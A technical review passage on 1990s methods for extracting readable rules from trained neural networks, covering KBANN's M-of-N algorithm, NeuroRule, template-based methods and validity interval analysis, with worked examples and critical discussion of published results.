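The M-of-N algorithm groups a unit's incoming connections by similar weight, then finds how many inputs in each group must be true for the unit to activate, rather than testing combinations of individual inputs. This works because inputs with equal weights are interchangeable. Grouping does little to shorten the search if every weight is different, as is common in a network that starts training from random weights. Towell and Shavlik designed the algorithm for networks that start from an expert's rules.

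### Turning rules into a network

Towell and Shavlik (1994) described KBANN, their program for translating a rule base into a network, in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*. The facts that the rules mention become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, and final conclusions become output units. For a conjunctive rule, KBANN sets the weight to 4 for each positive antecedent and −4 for each negated one. The threshold is 4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of positive antecedents.

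For the rule "A if B and C and D and not-E", the threshold is 10. When all four conditions hold, the weighted sum is 12, so the net input is 2 and the activation is 0.88. If any condition fails, the sum is at most 8 and the activation at most 0.12. The unit therefore computes the rule before training.

When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN creates a separate hidden unit for each rule with more than one antecedent. Each of these units connects with a weight of 4 to a unit for the conclusion, which has a threshold of 2, so any one of them can turn it on. If all the antecedents were connected directly to a single unit, a mixture of antecedents from two rules could turn it on when neither rule held.

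KBANN then adds inputs that aren't in the rules but that an expert thinks may matter, along with extra connections with weights near zero. Training can strengthen these connections if the original rules were incomplete. KBANN trains the network by backpropagation, but with cross-entropy in place of the usual error measure. It does this because a network built from rules gives confident answers from the start, and the usual measure makes only small corrections to answers that are confidently wrong.

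The expert's rules help most when examples are scarce. In tests on recognising promoters, KBANN's networks needed only about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate they reached with 80. Ordinary networks needed more than 50. On splice junctions, where there were far more examples, ordinary networks eventually did better than KBANN's by about two percentage points. This is awkward for rule extraction because the M-of-N algorithm was not designed for ordinary networks.

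Extracting rules from the trained network depends on two assumptions. The first, which KT and Subset also make, is that every unit is almost fully on or off. The second is that training leaves the meaning of each hidden unit roughly unchanged, so the unit can keep the name of the expert's term. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable in the networks they inspected, but noted that if the expert's rules lack a term the task requires, training may adapt an existing unit to fill the gap. The extracted rules would then use that unit's original name for a different concept.

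### From weights to rules

The algorithm has six steps:

1. **Group the links.** Each link into a unit starts as its own group. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two groups with the closest weights, and stops when no two groups are within 0.25 of each other.
2. **Average the weights.** Every link in a group receives the group's average weight.
3. **Remove weak groups.** The algorithm discards groups that can't affect whether the unit is on, or that make no difference on the training examples.
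4. **Retrain the thresholds.** Backpropagation adjusts the thresholds while the weights stay fixed. A steeper transfer function pushes the units closer to on or off.
5. **Write weighted rules.** Each unit becomes a rule that compares a weighted count of true antecedents with the threshold.
6. **Simplify.** Where possible, the algorithm replaces the weighted rule with rules that have no weights. If that would take more than five rules, it keeps the weighted one.

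In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik illustrated the steps with a unit that has seven links and a threshold of 10.9. Three links have weights near 6 and four have weights near 1. Averaging the weights within each group gives 6.1 and 1.1. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, which is not enough to turn the unit on. Two strong inputs alone add up to 12.2, which is enough. The weak links therefore never matter, and the unit becomes a single rule that requires at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs.

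Few groups are so clearly irrelevant, so step 3 has a further test. The algorithm sets a group's contribution to zero for each training example, and keeps the group only if this switches the unit on or off at least once. This test can remove the extra rules that small weights cause in a conjunctive search. In the earlier example, 20 extra inputs with weights of −0.1 turned one three-antecedent rule into 167,960 longer ones. If those inputs never changed the unit's state on a training example, the algorithm would drop them all and leave the short rule. But that rule would be wrong for any new case in which enough of the 20 inputs were true.

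For step 6, the 1993 paper gives the weighted rule that A is on if

5.1 × (number true of {B, C, D, E}) + 3.5 × (number true of {X, Y, Z}) > 10.

Only the two counts matter, so one can go through the possible counts for the first group and find how many of the second group are needed:

| True in {B, C, D, E} | Needed from {X, Y, Z} | Smallest sufficient sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 12.1 |
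| 2 or more | 0 | 10.2 |

This gives three rules:

- A if at least 2 of {B, C, D, E}
- A if at least 1 of {B, C, D, E} and at least 2 of {X, Y, Z}
- A if X and Y and Z

The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, but the two counts have only 20. Writing the same function with conjunctive rules would take 19 rules.

### The five-input unit as an M-of-N rule

The five-input unit from earlier has weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a threshold of 9. Grouping puts x2 and x3 together and leaves each of the other inputs on its own. x4 has no effect, so its group disappears. The weighted rule is then

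6x1 + 4 × (number true of {x2, x3}) − 4x5 > 9.

Going through the counts gives two rules, "x1 and x2 and x3" and "x1 and at least 1 of {x2, x3} and not-x5". That is already one fewer than the conjunctive list. To reach the single rule from the start of the report, one has to put x5 in the same group as x2 and x3, even though its weight has the opposite sign. Subtracting 4 when x5 is true is the same as adding 4 when x5 is false and raising the threshold by 4. The rule becomes

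6x1 + 4 × (number true of {x2, x3, not-x5}) > 13.

Checking each count now gives one rule, "x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not-x5}". The six steps group links by weight but don't include this change of sign. The published promoter rules keep negative weights in separate terms.

### How much work the grouping saves

Grouping the links takes time proportional to the square of the number of links per unit. Towell and Shavlik could not calculate exactly how long retraining the thresholds takes, but cited Hinton's estimate that backpropagation usually takes time proportional to the cube of the number of connections. They described the whole algorithm as approximately cubic in the number of links per unit, whereas Subset is exponential. For a unit with 50 links, 50³ is 125,000 and 2⁵⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵.

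The algorithm avoids part of the search through the form of its rules. One M-of-N rule completely describes the earlier unit with 50 equal weights, which has 126 trillion conjunctive rules. The algorithm avoids the rest by approximation, because averaging link weights and removing links change the function that the unit computes. It can also stop at a weighted rule when simplifying that rule would produce too many M-of-N rules. This limits the computation, but a weighted rule with many groups may be little easier to read than the original weights.

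### Two tests on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the algorithm on two problems for which they had examples and a rough set of expert rules. The promoter problem had 106 DNA sequences, half of them promoters. Each sequence was 57 nucleotides long (the four chemical "letters" of DNA), with four input units for each position. The expert's 14 rules required matches at two sites where an enzyme binds, called minus-35 and minus-10, and a suitable DNA shape, or conformation. These rules were so strict that they classified every sequence as a non-promoter, so their accuracy was 50%.

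Sequences in the splice-junction problem fell into three classes. They crossed from a part that cells keep to a part they cut out, crossed in the other direction, or did neither. Towell and Shavlik randomly chose 1,000 of the 3,190 available sequences. The expert's rules classified 61% correctly, again mostly by answering "no".

For each problem, they ran tenfold cross-validation ten times, dividing the examples into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. They compared the M-of-N rules with Subset's rules from the same networks and with three methods that don't use a network. C4.5 learned rules from the examples alone. LINUS also used C4.5, but gave it extra inputs showing whether each of the expert's conclusions held. EITHER revised the expert's rules directly. Its results came from an earlier thesis, and it could not handle the negated conditions in the splice-junction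 rules.

The paper shows error rates only as bars in a chart, but it reports which differences were statistically significant:

| Method | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| M-of-N algorithm | No significant difference from the networks | No significant difference from the networks |
| Subset | Significantly less accurate than M-of-N | Significantly less accurate than every other method |
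| C4.5 | Significantly less accurate than M-of-N | No significant difference from M-of-N |
| LINUS | Significantly less accurate than M-of-N | No significant difference from M-of-N |
| EITHER | Significantly less accurate than M-of-N | Not tested |

The comparison with Subset is the most informative about extraction, because both methods extracted rules from the same trained networks. The M-of-N rules kept the networks' accuracy, but Subset's rules did not, partly because the size of its rule sets was limited.

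The case for using a network at all is weaker. The network and its M-of-N rules beat every alternative on promoters, but C4.5 did about as well on splice junctions without a network or expert rules. Someone who only wanted accurate rules for splice junctions could have skipped both.

Even the promoter result doesn't show that the network was essential. Towell and Shavlik suggested that M-of-N rules suit the biology, because a promoter works when enough of several possible chemical bonds form, regardless of which. The rival methods could not easily express such a condition. Towell and Shavlik also argued that training a network allows smaller corrections than editing rules directly. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because only the network-based method produced M-of-N rules. A fairer comparison would include a method that revises M-of-N rules without a network. *A Recap of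 Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement* (Mooney and Shavlik, 2021) describes one called NEITHER, which Baffes and Mooney published in 1993.

### Could anyone read the rules?

Subset extracted 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents for splice junctions. The M-of-N algorithm produced fewer rules than the expert had supplied, with about the same total number of antecedents. Towell and Shavlik counted the M-of-N rules before the simplification step, which can split one rule into several. This somewhat favors their method, but the difference from Subset is still large. The M-of-N algorithm extracted nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 links that was trained on all the examples.

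Five of those nine still contained weights and a threshold. Towell and Shavlik admitted that the rules were "somewhat murky", but noted that biologists already used a similar format, the weight matrix, which scores each nucleotide at each position. They judged readability from rule counts and their own inspection, without asking biologists to use the rules.

Even a rule without weights can be harder to read than it looks. One of the extracted rules for the minus-10 site requires at least two of three matches (a C, an A and a T at particular positions) and forbids every nucleotide on a second list. That list includes C, G and T at the position where the rule looks for an A. Since every position holds exactly one nucleotide, the A is compulsory. The rule therefore requires the A and at least one of the other two matches, with some further restrictions.

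The extracted rules did convey something about the biology. They no longer contained the conformation conditions. EITHER also dropped these conditions and LINUS rarely used them, which suggests that they were of little use on these data and that their removal was not an artifact of the extraction method. The expert's rules required a perfect match at each binding site, whereas the extracted rules allowed partial matches and showed which substitutions would rule out a promoter.

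### The network's mistakes

Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the training examples and reported it separately for the cases that the network classified correctly and incorrectly:

| Problem and method | Overall agreement | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions, Subset | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |
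| Promoters, Subset | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters, M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |

The last row can't be right, because an average of 98% and 10% can't be 99%. The splice-junction figures for the M-of-N algorithm are consistent if the networks misclassified about 3% of the training examples. On those examples, the rules gave the network's answer less than a third of the time, but there were so few of them that overall agreement was still 93%.

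For promoters, the 10% figure probably comes from only a few cases, since KBANN's networks could usually learn all the promoter training examples. But all four rows show large differences in the same direction. Anyone who read these rules to find the network's mistakes would miss most of them, at least on the training examples.

How the algorithm simplifies a network probably explains part of this. In later tests on artificial problems, Towell and Shavlik traced some of the networks' errors to many weak links that together reflected chance patterns in the training data. The algorithm averages or removes such links. A small change to the weights is also most likely to change the answer in cases near the boundary between two classes.

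### Can rules be too accurate?

Towell and Shavlik reported that, in their first tests, the rules were significantly more accurate than the networks they came from on new cases in both DNA problems. They then changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting, which happens when a network learns accidental features of its training examples. The networks improved, the rules stayed about the same, and the difference was no longer significant.

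Towell and Shavlik proposed that extraction removed some of the networks' overfitting. They compared it to pruning, in which researchers delete parts of a network that contribute little and often find that it then predicts better. The rules showed a smaller gap than the networks between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones, which supports this explanation.

They tested the idea on the MONKS problems, two artificial tasks with 432 possible cases and known correct rules. In the harder task, a case belongs to the class if exactly two of its six features have specified values. They damaged the correct rules, for example by deleting or adding antecedents, and built networks from the damaged versions. They then trained each network on more and more cases to find how many the network and each set of extracted rules needed to classify all 432 correctly. In all but one of the 13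 variants whose results they plotted, the M-of-N rules needed fewer examples than the network. The Subset rules usually needed more than either, and on one variant they never classified every case correctly. The plotted results omit seven other variants of the harder task because the networks failed to learn even their training examples. In those cases, usually neither method recovered the correct rules.

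Whether this counts as successful extraction depends on what the rules are for. Mooney and Shavlik recalled that research on refining rules mainly aimed for higher accuracy than either expert rules or learning from examples alone. If someone plans to use the corrected rules and discard the network, leaving out the network's mistakes is an advantage.

Craven's definition of extraction requires the rules to match the network closely. Rules can be more accurate than their network only by disagreeing with it, so under this definition the extra accuracy is a fault. In the MONKS tests, rules that classified all 432 cases correctly when the network did not described the task well but the network inaccurately. A doctor who used such rules to decide whether to trust a diagnostic network would judge the network too favourably.

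Towell and Shavlik wrote that the rules from step 5 exactly re-express the network, but by then the algorithm has averaged the network's weights, deleted links and, in step 4, retrained the thresholds on the original data. The rules exactly describe this altered network, so some of their content comes from further learning. Their better accuracy is evidence that the whole procedure is a good way to learn rules. Showing that they explain the original network would require measuring their agreement with it, including on its errors and on new cases.

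### Hidden units without names

The expert's splice-junction rules lacked some intermediate terms the task needed, so Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, added five hidden units with random initial weights near zero. Each covered a stretch of up to 20 nucleotides. These units made both the network and its extracted rules more accurate.

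These units did not fit the algorithm's assumptions as well as the ones built from rules. They had no names, so the researchers labelled each one with the stretch of DNA it covered. They were less reliably on or off, so the researchers sometimes had to steepen their transfer functions gradually during training. The signs of their weights were arbitrary, which produced rules full of double negatives until the researchers reversed the signs of some units.

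After these repairs, the new rules were short and fairly stable. Of the 20 antecedents in a typical set, 14 appeared in at least six of the other nine training runs in the same cross-validation. The repairs were possible because the network had only a few added units, each with a limited set of inputs, and its other units already had names. In an ordinary network, every hidden unit starts with random weights and no name. Towell and Shavlik said such networks violate the method's assumptions, and Craven and Shavlik later changed the training procedure so that the weights would form groups.

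## Can a network be trained so that its rules are easy to read?

Several researchers in the 1990s changed the training procedure so that the finished network would be easier to turn into rules. One such system, *NeuroRule* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 1995), trains a network from random weights, removes most of its connections, and then lists everything the remaining ones can do. Unlike the M-of-N algorithm, it doesn't need an expert's rules to start from.

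### Training and pruning

NeuroRule's hidden units use the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and its output units use the logistic function. Training minimises the cross-entropy error plus a penalty on the weights:

penalty = ε₁ Σ βw² / (1 + βw²) + ε₂ Σ w²

Both sums run over all the weights, and ε₁, ε₂ and β are positive constants. In the first sum, each weight contributes between 0 and 1. If β is 10, a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.09, a weight of 1 contributes 0.91 and a weight of 5 contributes 0.996. Shrinking a weight from 1 to 0.1 therefore reduces the penalty far more than shrinking one from 5 to 1, so this part of the penalty pushes small weights towards zero and barely affects large ones. The second sum stops the large weights from growing too far.

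The pruning step uses two small numbers, η₁ and η₂, that add up to less than 0.5. Training has to bring each output within η₁ of its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. NeuroRule then removes two kinds of connection:

- a connection from an input to a hidden unit, if its weight multiplied by any of that hidden unit's outgoing weights gives a product no larger than 4η₂ in size
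- a connection from a hidden unit to an output, if its weight is no larger than 4η₂ in size

For the first kind, every product must meet the condition. The 4 comes from the slopes of the activation functions. Inputs are 0 or 1 and the hyperbolic tangent has a slope of at most 1, so removing an input weight w changes the hidden activation by at most |w|. That changes the output unit's net input by at most |vw|, where v is the outgoing weight. The logistic function has a slope of at most ¼, so the output changes by at most |vw|/4, which the condition limits to η₂. The output is therefore still within η₁ + η₂ of its target, which keeps it on the correct side of 0.5.

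For example, with η₁ = 0.35 and η₂ = 0.1, the limit is 0.4. An input weight of 0.5 leading to an outgoing weight of 0.6 has a product of 0.3, so NeuroRule can remove the input weight without changing the class of any example that met the training condition.

This guarantee covers one removal at a time. Small changes can add up, so NeuroRule retrains the network after each round and checks its accuracy. If no connection meets either condition, NeuroRule removes the input connection with the smallest product. It stops when accuracy falls below a chosen level, which was 90% in the experiments.

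### Function 2

Lu and colleagues used a set of artificial problems that Agrawal and others had devised for database research. Each record describes a person by nine attributes: salary, commission, age, education level, make of car, zip code, house value, years of home ownership and size of loan. The problem called Function 2 depends on only two of them. A person belongs to Group A in these cases, and otherwise to Group B:

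| Age | Salary |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 40 to 59 | 75,000 to 125,000 |
| 60 or over | 25,000 to 75,000 |

The training set had 1,000 records, with 5% random perturbation. The researchers turned numbers into binary inputs by dividing salary into steps of 25,000 and age into steps of ten years, with one input for each step. A salary of 60,000 turns on the inputs for "at least 25,000" and "at least 50,000" but not those for higher salaries. Coding all nine attributes took 86 inputs, and an 87th, which was always on, supplied the thresholds.

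The network started with four hidden units and two outputs, which gives 4 × (87 + 2) = 356 connections by the paper's formula, although the text gives 386. Pruning left 17 connections, three hidden units and seven inputs. Four of the inputs concern salary, two concern age, and one shows whether the person receives any commission. Pruning correctly removed every input for the other six attributes, which Function 2 ignores. The pruned network classified 96.3% of the training records correctly.

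The three remaining hidden units have four, two and five inputs, so they can receive only 16, 4 and 32 different input patterns, or 52 in all. Before pruning, a single hidden unit could receive 2⁸⁶. NeuroRule still lists every combination, but because it prunes first, it avoids the exponential search that limited KT and Subset.

### From activations to rules

The extraction algorithm, called RX, has four steps:

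1. Group each hidden unit's activations into clusters. The first training record's activation starts a cluster, and each later one joins the nearest cluster if it is close enough or else starts a new one. Replace every activation by its cluster's average. If the network then loses too much accuracy, repeat with a stricter limit on closeness.
2. List every combination of cluster values, compute the network's output for each, and write rules from hidden values to classes.
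3. For each hidden value in those rules, find the inputs that produce it.
4. Substitute the conditions from step 3 into the rules from step 2.

For Function 2, a limit of 0.6 gave three values for the first hidden unit (−1, 0 and 1), two for the second (0 and 1) and three for the third (−1, 0.24 and 1). That makes 18 combinations. The table shows the activation of the Group A output for each:

| h2 | h3 | h1 = −1 | h1 = 0 | h1 = 1 |
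|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Five combinations give Group A, and three rules cover them:

- Group A if h2 = 0 and h3 = −1
- Group A if h1 = −1, h2 = 1 and h3 = −1
- Group A if h1 = −1, h2 = 0 and h3 = 0.24

Step 3 then finds what produces each of these hidden values. (At one point the paper describes the input for age 40 the wrong way round. The final rules make sense only if it is on for people of 40 or over.)

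| Hidden value | Inputs that produce it |
|---|---|
| h1 = −1 | Some commission; or no commission, age 40 to 59 and salary below 125,000 |
| h2 = 0 | Age under 40 and salary below 100,000 |
| h2 = 1 | Age 40 or over; or salary of at least 100,000 |
| h3 = −1 | No commission; or age 60 or over and salary of at least 25,000 |
| h3 = 0.24 | Some commission, age under 40 and salary of at least 50,000; or some commission, age 60 or over and salary below 25,000 |

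In the first of the three rules, h2 = 0 requires an age under 40 and a salary below 100,000. There are two ways to get h3 = −1. One adds the condition "no commission", which gives a usable rule. The other requires an age of 60 or over, which contradicts the first condition, so RX discards it. Treating the other two rules in the same way leaves four:

1. Group A if age is under 40, there is no commission and salary is below 100,000
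2. Group A if age is 60 or over, there is some commission and salary is at least 25,000
3. Group A if age is 40 to 59, there is no commission and salary is below 125,000
4. Group A if age is under 40 and salary is at least 50,000 but below 100,000

Everyone else goes into Group B. Function 2 doesn't mention commission, but in these data people receive no commission exactly when their salary is 75,000 or more. "No commission" is therefore equivalent to "at least 75,000", and the rules match Function 2. The first rule is unnecessary, because everyone it covers earns between 75,000 and 100,000 and so also falls under the fourth.

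The match is impressive, but the rules would mislead someone who wanted to know what determines the groups, because they make commission look important. They would also fail on people whose commission didn't follow the usual pattern.

Clustering keeps the value of 0.24, which a method that treats every unit as fully on or fully off would have to round. Rounding it up to 1 would lower the output for the third combination rule from 0.93 to 0.11 and misclassify everyone under 40 who earns between 50,000 and 75,000.

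If a hidden unit still has too many inputs after pruning, NeuroRule trains a small extra network to predict the unit's cluster from those inputs, prunes that network too, and extracts rules from it. Most of the problems the researchers tried didn't need this step, but a genetics problem with 60 attributes did.

### How NeuroRule compared with C4.5

On the same Function 2 records, C4.5rules, the part of C4.5 that turns a decision tree into rules, produced 18 rules. Ten of these define Group B, which NeuroRule handles with a default, so the like-for-like comparison is between NeuroRule's four rules for Group A and C4.5rules' eight. NeuroRule's are still much easier to read. Two of the eight use house value or loan size, neither of which affects the group.

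The input coding gave NeuroRule some help, though. All the salary boundaries in Function 2 are multiples of 25,000, and the age boundaries are multiples of ten, so they fell exactly on the edges of the researchers' intervals. C4.5rules had to find its own cut-offs, and used 51,638 and 98,469 where the true boundaries are 50,000 and 100,000. A fairer test would have given both programs the same coded inputs, or put the true boundaries inside the intervals.

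Lu and colleagues reported accuracy on eight of the ten functions, using test sets of 1,000 records each. They left out Functions 8 and 10 because nearly all the records fell into one class.

| Function | Pruned network, test accuracy (%) | C4.5, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| 4 | 92.9 | 89.7 |
| 5 | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| 6 | 90.9 | 91.7 |
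| 7 | 91.4 | 93.6 |
| 9 | 90.9 | 91.8 |

C4.5 did better on four functions and the networks on three, with one tie. The networks averaged 94.9% and C4.5 averaged 94.5%. With test sets of this size, differences of about one point, as on Functions 5, 6 and 9, could easily be due to chance. The paper's introduction says that the extracted rules usually have a lower error rate than rules from decision trees, but this table doesn't support that. The paper's discussion more accurately calls the two approaches comparable. Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, likewise found rules from networks comparable with decision trees in accuracy, number and length.

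The 90% limit probably made the networks less accurate. On Functions 4, 5, 6 and 9, their final training accuracies were between 90.1% and 90.6%, and the researchers noted that the networks were more accurate before pruning. A higher limit would have kept more connections and probably produced longer rules.

Pruning can make rules short by omitting information, as it did for Function 4, which resembles Function 2 but also depends on education. NeuroRule described Group A with five rules, compared with ten from C4.5rules, and avoided irrelevant attributes such as the make of car. On 10,000 new records, two of the five rules were always right, while the other three were right 92%, 89% and 78% of the time. None of the five covers people aged 40 to 59 with the lowest or highest education level who earn between 100,000 and 125,000, although they belong to Group A. C4.5rules found a rule for those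 with the highest level.

All these data came from short rules, so a compact and accurate description was certain to exist, and a method only had to find it. Real data may not have such a description. NeuroRule also took longer than C4.5 because it has to train a network and then retrain it repeatedly.

### Matching weights to templates

RuleNet is a network whose training has the form of the rules built in. McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky designed it for tasks that turn one string of symbols into another, and describe it in *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*. A typical rule might be "if the first symbol belongs to category W and the third to category Y, swap the first two symbols and replace the third with *a*". The network has to learn the categories as well as the rules.

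A weight template is a pattern of weights that corresponds exactly to a rule. To make a unit detect one category in one position, the template sets one weight to some positive number φ, the rest to zero and the threshold to 0.5φ. For two conditions that must both hold, it sets two weights to φ and the threshold to 1.5φ. RuleNet starts with one rule, trains for 500 to 5,000 sweeps through the data, replaces the learned weights with the nearest template, adds another rule and continues. In one run, two rules covered about a quarter of the training examples after 8,000 sweeps, and five rules covered all of them after 20,000.

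In nearly every run that covered the whole training set, RuleNet recovered the rules that had generated the examples, and in the rest it found equivalent rules. On four test problems, with about 5% of the possible examples for training, it classified every new example correctly. Ordinary networks also learned the training examples perfectly but classified only 7% to 35% of the new ones correctly. Restricting the network to readable weights greatly improved its predictions here because the correct rules had exactly the form that the templates allowed. On a more natural task, working out the roles that nouns play in sentences, six rules covered 97% of the training sentences and handled 84% of the new ones correctly.

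Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, applied templates after training instead. Their method approximates each unit by an M-of-N rule. With inputs coded as −1 and 1, it needs at most one template for each choice of M and N. Each template keeps the N strongest connections, gives them all the same magnitude p with their original signs, and sets the rest to zero. The method chooses p to bring each template as close as possible to the real weights, then picks the closest template. For a unit with 20 inputs, this reduces 46 billion possible M-of-N expressions to 110 templates.

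The nearest template isn't always the one that behaves most like the unit. Recoded in this way, the five-input unit has weights of 3, 2, 2, 0 and −2 and a bias of −4. Its nearest simple template, at a squared distance of about 3.1, is 4 of {x1, x2, x3, not-x5}, which misses six of the eight inputs that turn the unit on. The rule 3 of {x1, x2, x3, not-x5} is slightly further away, at 3.2, but is wrong for only two of the 32 inputs. Alexander and Mozer's extended form, which allows one condition outside the M-of-N list, can express the exact rule, "x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not-x5}".

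Their rules kept nearly all the networks' accuracy on two real data sets. For predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes, the network scored 95.7% and the rules 95.9%. For diagnosing breast tumours, the figures were 95.8% and 95.2%. On promoters, a single rule was simpler but less accurate, reaching 87.6% against the network's 94.2%. Alexander and Mozer expected Towell and Shavlik's method to be more accurate, but considered its weighted rules too detailed for some readers. In some tests, they too adjusted the training, adding penalties that shrank the weights or discouraged hidden activations between on and off.

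### Pushing weights into groups

A less strict approach lets the weights take any value but encourages them to cluster. Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, did this with soft weight-sharing so that the M-of-N algorithm could work on ordinary networks. Nowlan and Hinton had invented soft weight-sharing to improve predictions. In Craven and Shavlik's version, each unit has five bell curves over the range of possible weights, and training penalises weights that fall where the curves are low. This pulls each weight towards the centre of a nearby curve, while the curves move and change width to fit the weights.

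Craven tested the combination on promoters and on NETtalk, a task about pronouncing English words:

| | NETtalk | Promoters |
|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 87.0% | 92.1% |
| M-of-N rule accuracy | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| C4.5rules accuracy | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| Fidelity of M-of-N rules | 91.5% | 89.3% |
| Number of M-of-N rules | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| Number of C4.5 rules | 233.5 | 23.2 |

The rules were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than those from C4.5. There were few of them, but they were long. On promoters, they had about 120 antecedents in total, compared with 47 for C4.5.

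Soft weight-sharing contributed little to these results. When Craven repeated the extraction on networks trained without it, the promoter rules were essentially the same. The NETtalk rules were just as accurate but had 725 antecedents instead of 616. (Another table in the thesis gives 662 instead of 616.) This surprised Craven, because Towell had reported that the M-of-N algorithm did not find small, accurate rule sets in ordinary networks. The results suggest that the algorithm's own grouping and retraining can make up for weights that start out scattered.

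Some training methods push the weights towards a few fixed values. A method by Blasig, which Craven describes, drives every weight towards −6, 0 or 6 and every threshold towards an odd multiple of 3. A unit with positive weights of 6 and a threshold of 9 then turns on when at least two of its inputs are on, so its rule can be read without a search. In *Extraction of crisp logical rules using constrained backpropagation networks*, Duch, Adamczak and Grabczewski (1997) combined weight decay with a second penalty that forces the surviving weights to 1 or −1, so that the network performs logical functions.

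### Hidden units that are already rules

RULEX avoids the search by changing the hidden units instead of the weights. *Rule extraction from a constrained error back propagation MLP* (Andrews and Geva, 1994) uses networks whose hidden units, called local bumps, each respond only to a limited region of the inputs. Sigmoid units can form a bump because subtracting one S-shaped curve from another that rises earlier leaves a hump between the two. RULEX translates each bump directly into a conjunctive rule. For instance, a bump covering ages from 40 to 59 and salaries from 75,000 to 125,000 would translate into the middle line of Function 2.

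Reading a rule off each hidden unit works best when the unit belongs clearly to one class. McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre, in *Knowledge Extraction from Local Function Networks*, studied radial basis function networks, whose hidden units respond most strongly near a central point. They found that several classes sometimes share a hidden unit and that other units contribute to no class. A rule read off such a unit reveals little about the network's output, so their algorithm also examines how the hidden units connect to the classes. RULEX's rules, like others that set a separate range for each input, also have trouble with slanting boundaries.

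### Which network do the rules explain?

Craven objected that all these methods lack generality. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. A special penalty or a special kind of hidden unit changes that bias. When an ordinary network predicts best, Craven argued, training a special network to get readable rules avoids the problem of explaining the better network, because the rules explain only the special one.

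Craven's doubts about graded activations and distributed representations apply here too, and the number of rules about single units grows with the network, even if the function it has learned is no more complicated. NeuroRule partly avoids these problems, since its clusters allow for graded values and its final rules contain only inputs, but it does so by first making the network very small. Craven accepted that Setiono and Liu's closely related method gave concise rules for networks with few hidden units, but criticised it for assuming so much about how the network was trained.

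Many users don't need a particular network. If a readable network predicts as well as an opaque one, a bank can use the readable one to sort loan applications. Craven and Shavlik described learning simple networks directly as a second way to get readable results, alongside rule extraction. Craven and Jackson developed an algorithm for this that builds a single unit step by step. At each step it adds the feature or pair of features that best predicts the class, favoring single features, and then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong. The result is a short weighted sum, a form that doctors and molecular biologists already used.

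This reply is convincing when the accuracies are equal, which someone has to check on each problem by training the ordinary network too. NeuroRule also needs to be compared with methods that use no network. On Lu and colleagues' eight functions, C4.5 was about as accurate as the pruned networks and faster to train, so the reason to prefer NeuroRule there is that its rules are shorter. The reply also doesn't apply to checking a network already in use, because NeuroRule would have to prune and retrain it first.

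## How does validity interval analysis prove a rule about a whole network?

Validity interval analysis checks rules against a trained network without pruning or retraining it. Its basic rules have the form "if the inputs lie in this box, the class is C", where a box is a set of ranges, one for each input. To prove such a rule, Thrun's method starts from the assumption that some input in the box gets a different class, then shows that no activations in the network are consistent with that assumption. Because the rules don't mention hidden units, these units can take values between on and off and don't need to be interpretable.

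Validity interval analysis is classed as pedagogical, but it works from the network's weights instead of querying the network as an oracle for its outputs on particular inputs. This matters most when the inputs are real-valued, because a box then contains infinitely many of them, and testing any finite number cannot rule out an exception among the rest.

### Gallant's interval test

Gallant had published a simpler test in 1993. As Craven describes it, the test fixes the inputs a rule mentions and lets every other input take any allowed value. It calculates the lowest and highest activation each hidden unit could have, then uses these ranges to find the lowest and highest output. If every output in that range gives class C, the rule is valid.

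For a single unit, this is the worst-case test from earlier, and it is exact. With hidden units, it can fail to prove a true rule because it treats their activations as independent. The hidden units receive the same inputs, so some of the combinations the test allows can never occur.

Consider a network with one input, x, between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h1 = logistic(4x)

h2 = logistic(−4x)

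The class is C when h1 + h2 exceeds 0.9. Because the logistic curve is symmetrical, the two activations always add up to 1, so every input belongs to C. Gallant's test rejects this true rule because it uses only the range of each activation. As x goes from 0 to 1, h1 rises from 0.5 to 0.982 and h2 falls from 0.5 to 0.018, so the test puts the sum between 0.518 and 1.482. The lower bound is below 0.9, but the sum could be that low only if x were 0 for one hidden unit and 1 for the other.

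### Assuming the opposite answer

Thrun's method gives each unit a validity interval, a range within which its activation must lie. In the example, x must lie between 0 and 1. The method then adds the opposite of the rule's conclusion, that h1 + h2 is at most 0.9, and works backwards from it:

- h2 is at least 0.018, so h1 can be at most 0.882. That requires x to be at most 0.503.
- h1 is at least 0.5, so h2 can be at most 0.4. That requires x to be at least 0.101.

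Any exception to the rule must therefore have x between 0.101 and 0.503. This smaller range narrows the ranges for h1 and h2, and the method can repeat the argument.

| Round | Range of x | Range of h1 | Range of h2 | Smallest possible sum | Where an exception could still be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
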